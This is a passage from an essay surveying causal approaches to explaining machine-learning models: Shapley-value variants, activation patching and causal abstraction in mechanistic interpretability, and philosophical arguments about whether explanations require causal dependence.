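E[*Y* | do(**X**_S = **x**_S)] = E[*f*(**x**_S, **X**_rest)],

where *Y* is the model's output. The marginal value function is therefore the correct causal one for the model, and we can use it without knowing how education and income are related in the world.

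In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) decline to make this distinction between true features and inputs. They object that marginal Shapley values ignore root causes that act through other features. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave roughly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Causal Shapley values, computed assuming that season affects weather, gave different explanations because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

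Both sets of scores can be right, because the marginal ones describe how the model uses its inputs and the causal ones describe how its predictions would respond to changes in the world. An applicant who asks whether the bank looked at her education needs the marginal score of 0. That score is misleading if she asks whether her education helped her get the loan, since educating people raises their chances of approval under Rule A.

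The causal score of 0.2 is the average of two effects of education. Giving people high education raises the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4, but changing education once income is fixed has an effect of 0.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct effect, measured with the distribution of the unknown features held fixed, and an indirect effect, which comes from changes in that distribution. If education causes income, education's 0.2 is entirely indirect and income's 0.3 is entirely direct. The applicant can then see both that Rule A ignores her education and that her education mattered.

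### Revealing causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. If education causes income, education must come first, so education gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and income gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom but keep the other three. Frye and colleagues argue that the axiom doesn't suit redundant features. If education completely determined income, the two would carry the same information about the output, and the axiom would require splitting the credit between them. Someone might reasonably want to give education all the credit because it is the root cause.

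Someone else might want the credit to go to income because it is the immediate cause. Frye and colleagues allow for this by reversing the permitted orders, so that effects come first. Education then gets 0 and income 0.5. The same causal knowledge therefore supports opposite scores, depending on which kind of cause interests the user.

The table shows the scores for education and income, in that order, under three assumptions about how the two are related. The frequencies in the data are the same in each case.

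| Shapley values | Education causes income | Income causes education | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Causal | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

The last column shows an error in the asymmetric method that Heskes and colleagues point out. If family wealth causes both features, neither comes before the other, so the method averages over both orders and gives education 0.2, even though changing education would affect neither income nor the decision. The asymmetric scores do measure effects of interventions if the causal order is complete and there are no hidden common causes, because the later features then have the same distribution whether all the earlier ones are observed or set.

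Heskes and colleagues also show that asymmetric scores can jump for no good reason. Suppose a fraud check flags a form if exactly one of two boxes has a tick, and applicants tick each box half the time, independently. On a flagged form, each box gets a score of 0.25. If we declare that the first box comes before the second in the causal order, though neither influences the other, the scores become 0 and 0.5, even though the model and the applicants haven't changed. The causal scores stay at 0.25 each.

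The asymmetric method's main advantage is that it can use very incomplete causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which include education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. That is a lot, because predicting the larger class for everyone would already be 76% accurate.

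An auditor who looked only at the ordinary scores could easily have missed how well sex predicts the network's output through the other features. But the auditor can't tell from the asymmetric score whether the network uses the sex field.

### Giving credit to arrows

Sharing credit between a cause and its effect can also make a feature's score depend on features the rule does not use. Suppose education causes income and the two always match. Each then has a causal score of 0.25. If the bank adds a field for professional qualifications, which education determines and which in turn determine income, each of the three features gets 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Income's score falls by a third, although Rule A still uses only income.

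In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to asymmetric causal Shapley values because these can give all the credit to the root cause and none to the features that the model uses. They give credit to the arrows in the causal graph instead of the features. An arrow matters if the output would change if the feature at its head still responded to the old value of the feature at its tail instead of the new one.

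When education and income always match, the arrow from education to income gets 0.5, the arrow from income to the decision gets 0.5, and the arrow from education directly to the decision gets 0. The credits add up to 1, twice the amount to be explained, because the same influence passes along two arrows in turn. Adding the field for qualifications would put one more arrow in the chain, also with a credit of 0.5, and leave the credit on income's arrow to the decision unchanged.

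The credits must add up to 0.5 across any line that separates the sources of the graph from the output. Wang and colleagues call such a line an explanation boundary and treat everything on the output's side of it as the model. If we draw it just before the decision, the model is Rule A and income gets all the credit. If we draw it just after education, the model also includes how education produces income, and education gets all the credit.

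This helps settle a debate about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", because researchers on the two sides often have different boundaries in mind. It doesn't justify the conditional score of 0.2 when income causes education, because education gets no credit for Rule A's decision under any boundary in that graph.

### Explaining outcomes instead of outputs

The methods described so far explain a model's output. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) extends attribution to outcomes that no one can compute from a formula, such as whether a company's customers stay. Its do-Shapley values use *v*(*S*) = E[*Y* | do(**X**_S = **x**_S)], where *Y* can be such an outcome. If *Y* is a model's output, the formula is the same as for causal Shapley values.

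Suppose that education causes income, and that people repay their loans if and only if they have high education, whatever they earn. For our applicant's repayment, education gets a do-Shapley value of 0.5 and income gets 0. Under Rule A, the marginal scores are 0 for education and 0.5 for income. Both sets of scores are correct, because repayment depends on education but Rule A approves people based on income.

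Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. The scores must add up to the total effect, and the sum for any group of features must approximate the effect of setting that group. A feature must get 0 if setting it never changes the outcome, whatever else we set. Two features must get equal scores if setting either one has the same effect in every context.

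The last of these is a symmetry axiom, but it compares the effects of interventions, so the scores can obey it and still distinguish causes from effects. Heskes and colleagues make a similar point against the asymmetric method, arguing that giving up equal credit is unnecessary once the value function uses interventions.

The do-Shapley formula also gives the right answer about the interest rate. Jung and colleagues assume that the outcome comes last in the causal order, so they would not list the rate among the features that explain the credit score. If we did list it, its attribution would be 0, because setting the rate to 4% leaves the expected score unchanged at 12.

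Other researchers have changed only part of the calculation. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, discuss a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Her blood glucose is about 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes. If she ate 120 grams, the carbohydrate fully explains a reading of 133 (85 + 48), but the same reading on an empty stomach would suggest diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected her from diabetes.

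Breakfast is a suppressor, like the relative's loan in the earlier example. It is statistically related to diabetes only once we know the glucose reading, which both affect. Martin and Haufe avoid this dependence by intervening on the features that form the context and observing the feature they are scoring. If someone sets the glucose reading, it no longer carries information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets a score of 0.

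Glucose still gets a positive score, even though diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse. That score makes sense for diagnosis, but it doesn't identify a cause of diabetes. Causal Shapley values for a well-trained diagnostic model would still give a large breakfast a negative score, but for a different reason. Raising the carbohydrate entry while keeping the glucose entry fixed lowers the predicted risk.

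In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) ask about a particular individual instead of an average. For our applicant, they would replace her education with a randomly chosen person's and let her income change as it would have in her case. If education causes income, her income would probably have been low without her education, but she might have earned a high income anyway.

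We never see the same person with both levels of education, so we couldn't settle this even if we knew the causal graph and the result of every possible experiment. The probabilities imply only that at most a ninth of applicants like her would have had high incomes either way. We can therefore only place the score for her education between 0.22 and 0.25, and the score for her income between 0.25 and 0.28.

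### Testing the methods

We can compare these methods using four criteria:

1. A feature gets a score of 0 if no intervention on it, alone or together with others, would change what is being explained.
2. The scores change if we reverse a causal arrow and thereby change the effects of interventions.
3. The scores separate direct from indirect effects.
4. The method states whether its target is the model or the world.

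| Method | 0 without an effect | Changes with the arrow | Direct and indirect effects | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | yes | no | direct only | the model |
| Conditional | no | no | mixed together | unclear |
| Asymmetric | only with a complete causal order and no hidden common causes | yes | mixed together | the model's output, when features change in the world |
| Causal | yes | yes | separate | the model's output, when features change in the world |
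| Shapley Flow | yes | yes | separate | the part of the graph beyond any chosen boundary |
| do-Shapley | yes | yes | mixed together | an outcome in the world or a model's output |

Heskes and colleagues also apply their split to the conditional scores, but it doesn't help there, because education would get an "indirect effect" of 0.2 on Rule A's decision even if income caused education.

The marginal method shouldn't be faulted for failing the second criterion. Reversing the arrow between education and income doesn't change what happens when a clerk edits the form, so scores that describe only the model should stay the same. We therefore have to apply the fourth criterion first. This defense doesn't apply to the conditional method, which fails because its scores describe neither the effects of editing the form nor the effects of changing anyone's education.

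A method that gave every feature a score of 0 would meet the first criterion, so Lee and colleagues add a requirement of explanatory power. Roughly, a feature must get a nonzero score if any method that meets the first criterion would give it a nonzero score. They also want abnormal causes to get higher scores than normal ones, on the grounds that people prefer explanations that cite something unusual. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) write in *FADO* that a later version of Lee and colleagues' report proves that no method can satisfy all of that version's requirements without causal assumptions.

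A method can meet all four criteria and still have the problems that critics found in ordinary Shapley values. If income and savings are independent and neither affects the other, the conditional, marginal and causal value functions are identical, so adding causal direction doesn't change the attributions. When Rule B approves someone with high income and low savings, her irrelevant savings still get an attribution of −0.125. The first criterion permits this because savings do matter for people with low incomes.

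Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report the assumptions behind them, including the value function. This would be an easy way to meet the fourth criterion. A reader who knows that a score for education is conditional can at least avoid concluding from it that the bank uses education.

### The missing causal graph

A score about the world needs information that the model doesn't contain. Editing the model's inputs and watching the output can identify causes in the world only under strong conditions. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, on average over the data, these edits change the prediction for exactly those features that directly cause the outcome in the world. For this to hold, the data must include every relevant variable and contain no independences beyond those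 the causal graph implies, none of the features can be an effect of the outcome, and the model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly.

Hidden variables make such inferences risky. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, so a model without temperature data will predict more drownings if we raise the figure for ice cream sales. Similarly, loan officers might have decided by education, while the bank trained Rule A on records without that field. Editing the income field would then change the prediction. Cheng and colleagues accept features like income as substitutes for the hidden cause. That may be good enough for checking whether a model is plausible, but a higher income would not have changed any officer's decision.

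The alternative is to supply the causal graph, though the methods differ in how much of it they need. Asymmetric Shapley values can use a single known cause. Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial order, plus a judgement about whether features at the same level share a common cause or influence one another. For do-Shapley values, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the graph is known and that the graph and data together determine the effect of setting every group of features. Hidden common causes can violate the second assumption.

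With *d* features, there are 2^*d* groups of features to check to see whether the effects of setting them can be determined from the data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita et al., 2026) proves that if this holds for each single feature, it holds for every group, which reduces the checks to *d*. The paper also saves time by skipping redundant interventions. For example, if education affects a decision only through income, setting both has the same effect as setting income alone. These results make the scores faster to compute when the causal graph is known, but they don't help find the graph.

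Bucur (2025), one of the developers of causal Shapley values, describes an approach by Ng and colleagues that weights SHAP scores by estimates of causal strength. Flaxman and colleagues go further and train a network, FADO, to predict the effects of interventions directly from a table of data. They generated artificial tables from randomly chosen structural causal models, so they knew the equations behind each table and could calculate the effect of intervening on each feature. The network took only the tables as input and learned to predict these effects over 150,000 training steps.

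For each feature in a new table, FADO gives one number for how much the average outcome would change, in standard deviations, if we intervened to move the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. These numbers describe effects in the world, so there is no trained model to explain.

In simple tests, FADO often got the direction right where SHAP could not. When the outcome caused a feature, the feature's average SHAP score was 0.52, while FADO correctly gave it 0.00. When one feature affected the outcome only through another, its true effect was 1.08. SHAP gave it 0.08, and FADO gave it 0.56, which is too small but clearly not zero.

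On 500 synthetic datasets with five features, linear effects and non-normal noise, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. SHAP wasn't designed to estimate these effects, so the comparison mainly shows how inaccurate it is when used that way. LiNGAM, an older method designed for this kind of data, had a correlation of 1.00. With normally distributed noise, where the data often fit several causal graphs equally well, FADO's correlation fell to 0.79 and LiNGAM's to 0.39.

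FADO also did slightly better than do-Shapley values on three of five kinds of data, even though the do-Shapley calculation used the true causal model. This is not very surprising, because the test measured agreement with the quantity that FADO learned to predict, whereas do-Shapley values average over interventions on several features at once. The do-Shapley values did better on the two kinds of data with hidden common causes, scoring 0.94 to FADO's 0.80 on one and 0.98 to 0.91 on the other.

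Learning from artificial data doesn't resolve whether education causes income or income causes education. A table of applicants and Rule A's decisions looks the same either way. If education causes income, moving people from low to high education raises the approval rate from 0.1 to 0.9, which is 1.6 standard deviations. If income causes education, the effect is 0. Flaxman and colleagues prove that in such cases the ideal prediction for their method is an average over the causal models that fit the data, weighted by how common they were in training. If these two models were equally common and no others fitted, the prediction would be 0.8 standard deviations, which is wrong whichever model is true.

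FADO's results on real data are mixed. On 124 randomised trials, its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network built to estimate the effect of one known treatment. In a marketing experiment, a company emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data that copied the visits with some noise, so changing the column could not have affected the visits. FADO gave this column an effect of 1.03 when it should have been zero, and gave the email an effect of −0.01, which underestimated its real effect.

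## Causal tests on the inside of a network

Suppose two networks each add three digits. One adds the first two digits and then the third, while the other adds the last two and then the first. Both return 7 for the digits 1, 2 and 4, and they agree on every other input. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients scores the digits 1, 2 and 4 in both networks. The only abductive explanation of the 7 in either network is all three digits, because no smaller set guarantees that sum. These methods, like Shapley values and nearest-input counterfactuals, use only the function from inputs to outputs, so they can't show which network we have. To find out, we have to intervene on the steps in between.

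Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a case where those steps matter. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, classified a picture of an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label may correctly show what the output depended on, but Kästner and Crook point out that it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on a written word as if it were the object. Researchers found part of the answer inside the model, in neurons that respond to both pictures and text, and this finding made such errors easy to predict.

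Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) names three parts of this work. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), look for the part of the network that performs each one (localisation), and then work out how the parts together produce the behaviour (recomposition).

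### Copying a value from one run to another

The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching. An activation is the value that a neuron takes on a particular input. For our adding networks, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 4, and record the output, 7.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 9, and record the activation we want to test.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 4 again, but overwrite that activation with the value from the second run.
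4. Compare the new output with 7.

In the first network, the activation is the sum of the first two digits, which is 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. Copying the 9 into the first run gives 9 + 4 = 13. In the second network, the activation is the sum of the last two digits, which is 14 in the second run, so copying it into the first run gives 1 + 14 = 15. The experiment therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same output for every input.

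### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

We predicted the 13 from a model with two equations:

subtotal = first digit + second digit

answer = subtotal + third digit.

This model is a causal abstraction of the first network if interventions on the two always have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

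τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)),

where *L* is the network, *H* is the simpler model and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates the intervention into one on the simpler model, and τ translates the network's state into values of the simpler model's variables. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model.

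*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple model checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) for the first pair. The two activations are equal only if the objects match, so together these neurons correspond to the variable "the first pair matches".

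Networks that learn the task from examples spread one variable over many neurons. Suppose an adding network stores its subtotal *p* and the third digit *z* in two neurons, as *u* = 2*p* + *z* and *v* = *p* + 2*z*, and then computes the answer as (*u* + *v*)/3. For the digits 1, 2 and 4, *u* is 10 and *v* is 11. For 4, 5 and 9, both are 27. Copying only *u* from the second run into the first gives (27 + 11)/3, or about 12.7, a value with no meaning in the simpler model. But if we first convert *u* and *v* back into *p* and *z*, we can change *p* from 3 to 9, convert back to get *u* = 22 and *v* = 17, and obtain the expected answer, 13.

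Distributed alignment search learns a conversion like this from examples of what the simpler model predicts. Researchers score it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the simpler model predicts. In earlier work, Geiger and others found that no groups of neurons in a trained network matched the model of the pairs task. They did find matching groups after a rotation, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of the activations.

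### What a successful swap establishes

A swap can change the output even if the network doesn't need the part we changed. Suppose an adding network computes the subtotal twice and uses whichever copy is larger. Replacing one copy's 3 with a 9 changes the answer from 7 to 13, but setting that copy to zero leaves the answer at 7. Rule B has the same structure, since high income and high savings were each enough.

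Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that researchers often overlook such limits. They sort claims using Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge, which we can apply to the subtotal:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can we read the subtotal from this layer? | A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations |
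| Intervention | Does changing this layer change the answers, on average? | Patching over many inputs |
| Counterfactual | For 1, 2 and 4, would the answer have been different if the subtotal had been 9? | A causal model that specifies what stays fixed |

Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. For example, a probe might find the subtotal in a layer that no later step uses.

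Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They assigned one level to each claim's method and another to its wording. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention and "encodes" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method, usually by one level. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused.

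Language models did most of the classifying. When seven of them repeated it, they agreed only moderately on the level of the wording (0.56, where 1 is perfect). The result also depends on reading "encodes" as a strong causal claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

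They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That is true of claims about a loan applicant's life, but we can run a network again on exactly the same input with one activation changed. If we also fix any random choices, the result shows what the output would have been with that change. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching answers counterfactual questions about language models. I think it does for a single input and a precisely specified change. The harder questions are whether the result holds for other inputs and whether changing other parts of the network would have had the same effect.

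### States that the network never reaches

Patching also combines activations that may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose joint activations, for one class of inputs, always lie within a circle of radius *r*. If we take the first activation from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*), we get (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.4*r* from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three popular methods on real networks, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three produced states unlike those that occur naturally.

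This is harmless to many claims if later steps ignore the difference. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and otherwise to class B. The third unit is zero on every natural input. A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average difference between the two classes to the activations. For one of the two B inputs, this works only because it switches on the third unit. Someone who saw the output change might conclude that they had found how the network recognises class A, when they had used a route that it never takes by itself. (For the other B input, the change goes through a unit that some class A inputs also use.)

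Like the impossible loan applications, this impossible state reveals a real dependence, since the output would change if the third unit became active. But that dependence doesn't affect any output the network actually produces, so it can't explain those outputs.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising swaps that leave the network far from natural states in which the simpler model's variables have the same values. On an artificial task, the penalty cut their measure of this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also helped the learned conversion work on classes it had not seen. They stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden route, and they have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

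### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations of the same network can all get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different places in total.

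When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

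These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. Removing everything outside a circuit tests only whether that circuit is sufficient, and more than one circuit may be sufficient. The disagreement between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different intermediate steps and both passed the intervention tests meant to tell them apart.

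Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Defenders of distributed alignment search gave this reply when critics showed that the method can work through normally dormant pathways. It is a good reply for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it doesn't help someone who asks which steps the network took. To answer that question, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network and give causal grounds for leaving out any part.

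### When the translation does the work

The conversion between *u* and *v* and the subtotal was simple arithmetic. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the conversion can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
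- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations in the first layers still identify the input, so a complicated enough conversion can compute what the algorithm would do and output a state that makes the network do the same. The conversion then performs the computation we wanted to find in the network.

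This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested whether the models matched an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible conversion, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the pairs task, it exceeded 80% for an untrained network. With linear conversions, which allow only weighted sums, accuracy followed the language model's actual performance much more closely during training.

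The flexible conversions worked on new sentences, but failed when the sentences contained names not seen in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information, and they can't fully justify the assumption that storage is linear.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal explanation trivial. They compare the simple model of the pairs task with a second model, which computes the answer from all four objects in one step. The second model also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. We can translate the second model into the simple one, because the second pair matches exactly when the record and the answer are both true or both false. But to imitate setting "the first pair matches" to true in the simple model, we have to overwrite the record and replace the rule that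 produces the answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues count this as an intervention, so on their definition the second model implements the first. If we could only overwrite values, the two models would respond differently to interventions, because changing the unused record never affects the answer. The two equation systems for the credit score differed in the same way. The triviality result therefore counts more against a very permissive notion of intervention than against requiring explanations to track causal dependence. But allowing us to overwrite only individual neurons would exclude the harmless conversion of *u* and *v*, so we still need a principle for deciding which conversions to allow.

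They propose that a good explanation should predict what the network does in new cases. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear conversions helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This test would reject the conversions that failed on new names. It shares Hempel's emphasis on prediction but, unlike the DN model, also requires correct predictions about interventions.

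### Making causation part of the definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build causation into the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They require its explanations to have four properties:

- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself, not the prompts and tools around it.
- **Ontic:** they cite things that really exist in the network, not just useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they trace the process from input to output without gaps.
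- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

A deduction from general laws would fail the third condition, and so would a correlation between an activation and an output.

They start from the claim that networks which generalise have learned some of the structure in their training data. They think the resulting internal steps already form an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. They also appeal to what researchers in the field do, and describe the focus on the network rather than the wider system as a historical accident.

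Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is a reasonable account of what the field is looking for, but it doesn't show that other explanations fail. They say that interpretability research outside their definition can still be useful. Erasmus and colleagues could accept the definition and still hold that a deduction from the weights explains a mammogram's classification.

Méloux and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that a network contains an implicit explanation for researchers to find. A network performs one definite computation on each input, but researchers want a shorter description of it, and several may fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on how much precision someone needs. A rough account of a model's steps may be enough to steer it, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires an account that also holds for inputs nobody has tried.

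## Arguments for and against requiring causal dependence

Steering a model and guaranteeing its behaviour are only two of the things people want explanations for. The main argument for requiring causal dependence starts from what people do with explanations:

1. People want explanations of a model's outputs so that they can understand the outputs, contest them, correct the model or act to get a different result.
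2. All of these uses require knowing what would have changed the output.
3. Statements can entail an output without providing this knowledge.
4. Therefore, statements that entail an output do not always explain it.

### What people do with explanations

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. That use is realistic, but the argument doesn't cover others. A customer may only want to check that a company has the right data about her, and an auditor may want proof that a model always meets some requirement.

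The second premise is most obviously true when someone wants to act on an explanation or correct an error. Advice on how to get a loan is a claim about what would change the decision, and a developer who wants to remove an error has to change something the error depends on.

Contesting a decision doesn't always require knowing what it causally depended on. An applicant might object to a bank's model having her ethnicity as an input, even if it made no difference to the decision, and a list of the inputs is enough to support that objection. But if a clerk mistyped her income, the mistake matters to the decision only if the correct figure would have changed it.

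How we define understanding determines whether it requires knowledge of causal dependence. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adopts the view of the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski that we understand something if we can correctly say what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, understanding requires knowledge of causal dependence by definition. Hempel, who thought that we understand an event once we see that it was to be expected, would reject this definition.

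Even on the what-if view, telling people what would have changed an output may not help them understand the model. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people received advice from an AI system. Those who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that decided the advice or predicting the advice in new situations. Those who saw rules did better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. Most evaluations of counterfactual explanations did not test for such failures, since only 36 of 117 papers in one survey included tests on users.

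The difference may arise because a counterfactual describes a single changed case, while a rule covers many. For example, an applicant with a high income can infer from the rule "The bank approves everyone with a high income" that she would still be approved if any of her other details changed. Deductive explanations use general statements of this kind.

### What a deduction leaves out

The third premise is true of many deductions. We can deduce an applicant's approval from "Rule A approves everyone in the higher tax band" and the fact that she is in that band, but we can't deduce that Rule A would have refused her if her income had been low.

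A deduction from the complete model is different, because anyone who has Rule A's formula can work out its decision for any form. Similarly, a hospital with all the weights of the mammogram classifier could alter an image and calculate the new category. The staff might not know which alterations to try, but the weights determine the result of each one. So the third premise is false of the deductions that Erasmus and colleagues had in mind, at least for questions about changed inputs.

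Even a complete formula can leave out the direction of dependence. For example, a formula relating a credit score to income and savings doesn't specify that the score depends on them unless we read it as an instruction to calculate the score from them. If we read it that way, our premises already include a claim about what depends on what.

The three premises also don't entail the conclusion. Someone could accept all of them and say that a deduction nobody can use is still an explanation, just a bad one. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, that statements which serve none of the listed uses do not explain. A supporter of the entailment thesis could answer that the tax-band deduction is useful because it lets us predict the approval. But a falling barometer lets us predict a storm equally well, and few people think it explains the storm.

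The argument counts against citing a single guarantee but not against giving people the whole list, so it also supports a weaker requirement than the dependence thesis. Suppose an applicant with high income and high savings learns that these are the only two minimal guarantees of her approval under Rule B. She can work out that she would still be approved if she lost either one, but not if she lost both. This works for any classifier, because we can always derive the contrastive explanations from a complete list of the abductive ones.

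### Is the true causal model necessary?

Karimi defends the much stronger claim that we need a system's true causal model to explain it fully. Karimi asks six questions, two each about the data, the model and a particular decision, and assigns these pairs to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual.

The theorem that the true model suffices is fairly uncontroversial. From a complete structural causal model, we can calculate how the data are distributed, what any intervention would do and what would have happened in a particular case. But the answers might still be useless to people. Karimi accepts that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would not help anyone until someone translated it into familiar concepts.

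Karimi defines a complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart. Any other model must then get at least one answer wrong, which proves the theorem that the true model is necessary. Karimi's proof goes through the questions one at a time, but this shorter argument is enough, and nothing in it is specific to causation. Suppose we define a complete answer as a list of exactly what follows from a network's true weights, and assume that different weights always differ in at least one such consequence. The same steps then prove that a complete explanation requires the true weights, so a supporter of the entailment thesis could use the argument just as well.

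Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. Researchers almost never have this classifier, but it gives them a limit to approach. The comparison fairly describes how an ideal can be useful. But people agreed that predictions should have few errors before anyone defined the best possible classifier, and they still disagree about whether explanations should match a causal model.

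The theorem also concerns all six questions together, but someone with a false causal model can answer most of them correctly. Two models can differ on whether education causes income and still give the same result for what Rule A does when a clerk edits a form. Karimi notes that two models can fit the same data even if a causal arrow points in opposite directions in them, and that the two questions about the data cannot distinguish them. So even by Karimi's definitions, someone can answer those two questions correctly while mistaking a cause for its effect.

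A better argument in the same paper is that explanations citing causal mechanisms should remain true for longer, because usually only one mechanism changes when circumstances change. For example, if the government moves the threshold for the higher tax band, the generalisation about tax bands may fail, but Rule A will still approve exactly the people with high incomes. This is a good reason to prefer causal explanations, and it does not depend on any definition of a correct answer.

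This doesn't show that explanations always require causal knowledge, and Karimi does not think they do. How much they require depends on what the person using them wants to do. Correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

### Unification instead of causation

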